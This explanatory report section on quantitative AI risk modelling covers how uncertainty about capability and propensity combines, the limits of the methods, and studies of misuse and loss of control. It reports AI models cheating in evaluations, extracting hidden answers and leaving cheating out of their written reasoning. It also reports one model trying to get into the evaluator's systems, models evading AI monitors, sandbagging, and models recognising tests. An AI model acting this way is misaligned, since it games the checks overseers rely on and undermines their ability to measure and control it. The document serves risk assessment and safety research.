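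In the example, the developer starts with 0.26 bits of uncertainty about whether the model will attack. A perfect test of the model's strength would reduce this to 0.24 bits on average, a drop of only about 8%. A result showing that the model was weak would lower the uncertainty to 0.14 bits, but one showing that it was strong would raise it to 0.47 bits.

Yet the same test would change the risk estimate from 1.5% to either 0.02% or 5%. Entropy doesn't measure how harmful an action is, and capability affects both how likely an attack is and how much harm it does. A capability test can therefore greatly improve an estimate of how dangerous a system is even if it does little to help predict what the system will do.

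### Small risks with wide margins

For rare catastrophes, a developer may know each factor only to within a power of ten. Suppose its best guess is that a model would attempt something catastrophic in one of every 1,000 deployments (its propensity) and that one attempt in 1,000 would succeed (its capability). The developer is 90% confident that each true value lies between a tenth of its guess and ten times it.

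To calculate with this, assume that each value has a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. (This works for small chances but not for large ones, because a lognormal distribution allows values above 100%.) The median risk is then one in a million. If the two values are independent, the margin of error is

10^√(1² + 1²) = 10^1.41 ≈ 26

The 90% interval therefore runs from one in 26 million to about one in 39,000. The margin is less than a factor of 100 (10 × 10) because the developer is unlikely to have badly underestimated both values at once. But if the two are perfectly correlated, so that a model ten times as capable as expected is also ten times as likely to make the attempt, the margin is the full factor of 100.

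| Correlation between capability and propensity | Margin of error | Margin once capability is known | Expected risk ÷ median risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 10 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 54 | 7 | 19 |
| 1 | 100 | 1 | 50 |

In the independent case, perfect knowledge of capability reduces the margin from 26 to 10, not to 1, because the developer still knows no more about propensity. Correlation increases the initial uncertainty but makes a capability test more useful, since the test then also gives information about propensity. If the correlation were perfect, a capability test would remove both uncertainties, but nobody should expect that in practice.

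The last column gives the average risk, which is higher than the median because a few very bad possibilities pull it up. For a lognormal distribution, the average is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm. Here σ is 1.40 for each value, since a factor of 10 is 1.645 standard deviations. If the two values are independent, their combined σ² is 3.92, so the average is e^1.96 times the median, or about 7 times. If they are perfectly correlated, σ² doubles and the average is about 50 times the median.

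This difference could change a decision. Suppose the harm would cost 100,000 times as much as controls that would prevent it. The controls are then worth imposing if the expected risk is above 10 in a million. A developer that used the median would estimate the risk at 1 in a million and not impose them. A developer that used the average but assumed independence would estimate it at 7 in a million and make the same decision. A correlation of only 0.18 would raise the expected risk to 10 in a million.

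### Do capability and propensity rise together?

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts in AI, cybersecurity and risk. It says that most current risk models assume their parameters are independent, an assumption that is "rarely justified". For instance, an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at hiding it from detection. But estimating the correlations is a lot of work, because five parameters form 10 pairs and ten parameters form 45. The estimates may also be too uncertain to be worth including.

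Those correlations are between one ability and another. The evidence on whether more capable models also behave worse is mixed. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared three Qwen models with step-by-step reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning generally made the models more capable, but it also raised by 18% to 33% their scores for what the researchers call misaligned motives, such as seeking power or flattering the user.

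On the other hand, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found no clear trend in cheating as capability increased. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the scope of a hacking exercise or broke its rules to reach the goal. All five models it tested did so in some runs. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, with 475 runs per model. AISI thinks training details matter a good deal, as well as raw ability. Five models from two companies are too few to rule out a modest correlation, which would have changed the decision above.

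The risk can rise even if stronger models cheat no more often. AISI points out that a more capable model may find ways to cheat that do more damage or are harder to detect. In the sum, P(harm given a and c) would then increase while P(a given c) stayed the same.

### Actions missing from the list

The sum includes only actions that somebody has thought of, and leaving an action out has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. If incomplete elicitation hides an ability, the developer puts too little weight on the higher capability levels and also leaves out the actions that the ability would make possible. For example, a list drawn up before the attack on Hugging Face would probably have left out a joint attack by hundreds of agents.

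Jackson and colleagues therefore warn that many risk models may in effect give only lower bounds on risk. A lower bound can still help a developer compare two safeguards or find the most dangerous route to some harm, but it is much less suitable for showing that a system is safe.

A developer could add a term to the risk estimate for actions it hasn't listed. It couldn't determine the size of that term by testing the listed actions, though its record of past surprises might help. The term should probably be larger for a more capable system, which can act in more ways that its developers haven't considered, so action uncertainty depends on capability here too.

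### When cheating spoils the measurement

A system's behaviour can also make its capability harder to measure. Sol, which sometimes extracted hidden answers, cheated more than any public model METR had tested with the same basic set-up. METR therefore calculated its 50% time horizon in three ways:

| How METR counted attempts that involved cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
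| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. Discarding the attempts left it with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR relied on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge whether Sol could automate AI research, and concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

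The best way to count cheating on a test depends on the risk being estimated. A model that finds a hidden answer hasn't shown that it can do weeks of research, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its research ability. Counting it as a failure may understate that ability, since the model might have been able to do the task honestly. But someone estimating the risk of hacking would treat extracting hidden files as evidence of a relevant skill.

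Better detection would help, but AISI found that simple ways to detect cheating are unreliable. When asked about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning. In one exercise that AISI accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's systems. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before publishing capability results, and it treats its cheating rates as lower bounds. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also found that agents can use their tools to cheat in evaluations.

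The more often a model cheats, the less reliably its score measures its capability, so a stronger tendency to cheat can also make its capability more uncertain. Sandbagging also makes the score less reliable, but by lowering it. A developer that combined a capability score with a measured rate of cheating as though the two were independent would be too confident in the resulting risk estimate.

METR found Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect more dangerous tendencies. A later model that seemed much better behaved might worry METR more, because METR would have to consider whether the model had learned to avoid detection.

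### Surer of the result, less sure of the method

Entropy can also quantify the Vingean view that a stronger system's results are easier to predict but its methods are harder to predict. Suppose two models have been told to break into a computer network. The weak model knows one way in and succeeds 30% of the time. The strong model knows 20 ways, is equally likely to use any of them, and succeeds 99% of the time.

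The entropy of the result falls from 0.88 bits for the weak model to 0.08 for the strong one, while the entropy of the method rises from zero to 4.3 bits. Someone who only wants to know whether the strong model will get in can ignore which method it uses, since all 20 lead to nearly the same result.

Suppose a weak model has one method of attacking a network and a strong model has 20. If the network's defender blocks the weak model's method, the risk from that model falls to zero. Blocking one of the strong model's methods barely reduces the risk, because the model can use another. The defender would need a safeguard that works against all 20, such as disconnecting the network. It therefore makes sense to group actions in a risk estimate by which safeguards would stop them.

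### A model of AI-assisted cybercrime

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied this kind of calculation to nine kinds of cyberattack, from simple phishing to espionage by states. For each, they estimated the expected damage per year as a product of four factors:

number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

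Murray and colleagues estimated each factor for attackers with little or no AI, for attackers with the best AI of October 2025, and for attackers with an AI that could solve every task in two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Nine cybersecurity experts supplied estimates and ranges for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used a language model to simulate five experts.

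The researchers then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to get a distribution for the total damage. They took all the values in each draw from the same expert, so that a draw could reflect one expert's pessimism about several factors at once. This keeps some of the correlation between factors that a simpler calculation would lose.

In almost every scenario, the spread of possible damage widened as the AI became more capable. Murray and colleagues had fixed the AI's benchmark score in each case, so this uncertainty remained even when the score was known. Some of the widening occurs because larger amounts of damage tend to vary by larger amounts. But in the ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates also had more extreme values at higher capability after the researchers corrected for scale. The simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. The human experts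 were judging AI that nobody had yet seen, so their wider ranges may reflect its unfamiliarity as much as its capability.

Learning the exact value of any one factor, such as the number of attackers, would still have left a wide range for the total. A better capability test would not have removed most of the uncertainty in this model, though it might have helped the experts narrow several of their ranges at once.

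In two of the results, for espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies, the best AI of 2025 seemed to reduce the expected damage. The simulated experts thought AI tools might hinder attackers. They also tended to give narrower, more symmetrical ranges for attackers with AI than for attackers without it. A narrower range can lower the average even if the middle estimate hardly changes, so part of the apparent fall in risk came from the simulated experts' greater confidence.

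The attackers in all nine scenarios are people misusing AI, so action uncertainty here is mostly about how many criminals there are and how often they attack. The estimates don't include the AI's own propensities. Murray and colleagues also assumed that attackers had unrestricted access to the AI, so a model's refusals don't reduce the estimated risk.

New kinds of attack are also a problem for the method. If nobody currently makes a certain attack, the number of attackers is zero, and multiplying zero by any increase due to AI still gives zero. The researchers' example is unskilled hackers attacking the industrial controls of a uranium processing plant. To estimate that risk, someone would have to propose a number of attackers without any past cases to base it on.

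### When the AI is the attacker

Huang and colleagues treat the AI itself as the possible source of harm. They used 29 sets of test tasks to score each of 13 models on misaligned motive, harmful capability and evading monitoring, then multiplied the three scores into one. They then ran the models through 400 simulated cases and counted a failure only if the model achieved the harmful objective and an AI monitor missed it.

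Models with higher combined scores failed more often, with a correlation of 0.84. With only 13 models, the true correlation could plausibly be between about 0.54 and 0.95. For particular models in particular scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the scores accounted for about a third of the variation in failure rates. Capability alone predicted failure poorly. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini failed more often, which the researchers attribute to its greater tendency to evade monitoring.

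This is decent evidence that combining measurements of capability and behaviour predicts trouble better than measuring capability alone. But the combined score is not a probability, so the highest value, 0.17, doesn't mean a 17% chance of losing control. The models also scored well at recognising what kind of situation they were in. If they could recognise both the test tasks and the simulations as artificial, they might behave consistently across the two and still behave differently in real use.

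Multiplying the same few factors in every case can also hide risks. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) warns against a single formula of this kind because different routes to catastrophe depend on different things. A model with no harmful motive would score zero in Huang and colleagues' formula, but a criminal could still use it to do harm. An estimate of total risk has to add a calculation for misuse, like Murray and colleagues', to the one for harm the system causes on its own.

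### The chance that the calculation is wrong

Everything so far assumes that the risk model itself is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2010), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small risks, the chance of a mistake in the argument can matter more than the number it produces. The full probability is

P(harm) = P(sound) × P(harm given sound) + P(flawed) × P(harm given flawed)

Suppose the developer in the earlier example settles on an expected risk of 7 in a million, below its limit of 10. It also thinks there is a 1% chance that its whole approach is flawed, in which case the risk would be one in 1,000. The full estimate is then

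0.99 × 7 + 0.01 × 1,000 ≈ 17 in a million

which is above the limit. A much lower figure from the risk model wouldn't have helped. If the model had given one in a billion, the full estimate would still be about 10 in a million, almost all of it from the possibility of a flaw. With a large risk, the same doubt hardly matters. An estimate of 5% would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

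The hard part is choosing the two numbers for the flawed case. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, so the risk might be tiny anyway. But a developer that leaves out the possibility of a flaw is in effect setting it to zero, which is harder to defend than a rough guess. An argument about an AI system's risk can be wrong about many things, including whether the model tried its best in capability tests and whether it recognised behavioural tests as tests.

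Murray and colleagues' results give some idea of how large such errors can be. Human and simulated experts estimated the same quantities in the same ransomware model, but the increases in risk they attributed to AI sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

Jackson and colleagues recommend building several risk models with different assumptions and comparing the results. Agreement between the models would justify more confidence, and disagreement would show which assumptions matter most. However, the models may agree closely because they share a mistake, for example if they all rely on the same benchmark score and the AI was sandbagging.

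### Do the numbers create false precision?

Critics can reasonably object that an estimate made by multiplying guesses is still a guess. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop worried that very detailed models give a false sense of accuracy when the data are poor. Nobody can check the estimates against past AI catastrophes the way insurers check flood models against records of floods. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures to make decisions.

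The defence of numerical estimates is that decision-makers have to act on some view of the risk anyway, and numbers make that view easier to criticise. Two experts who both call a risk "serious" may not notice that their estimates differ by a factor of 100, or that they disagree only about the number of attackers. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), the companion paper to Murray and colleagues' study, adds that a risk model can show where the largest uncertainties are and where further evaluations would help most.

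In an adjusted version of the earlier example, the developer has tested capability thoroughly and knows it to within a factor of 2, but still knows propensity only to within a factor of 10. If the two are independent, the expected risk is about 3 in a million, and the controls stay off. The developer can afford one more study, which would measure either capability or propensity perfectly.

A perfect measurement of capability has less than a 0.1% chance of raising the expected risk above the limit of 10 in a million, compared with about 6% for a perfect measurement of propensity. More capability testing would almost certainly not change the decision, so the developer should spend the money on studying behaviour. In a field where capability was more uncertain than propensity, the same calculation would favour capability tests.

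This conclusion doesn't depend on exact numbers. If the developer's median estimate were twice as high, the chances of changing the decision would be quite different, at about 7% for the capability study and 14% for the propensity study, but the propensity study would still be the better choice.
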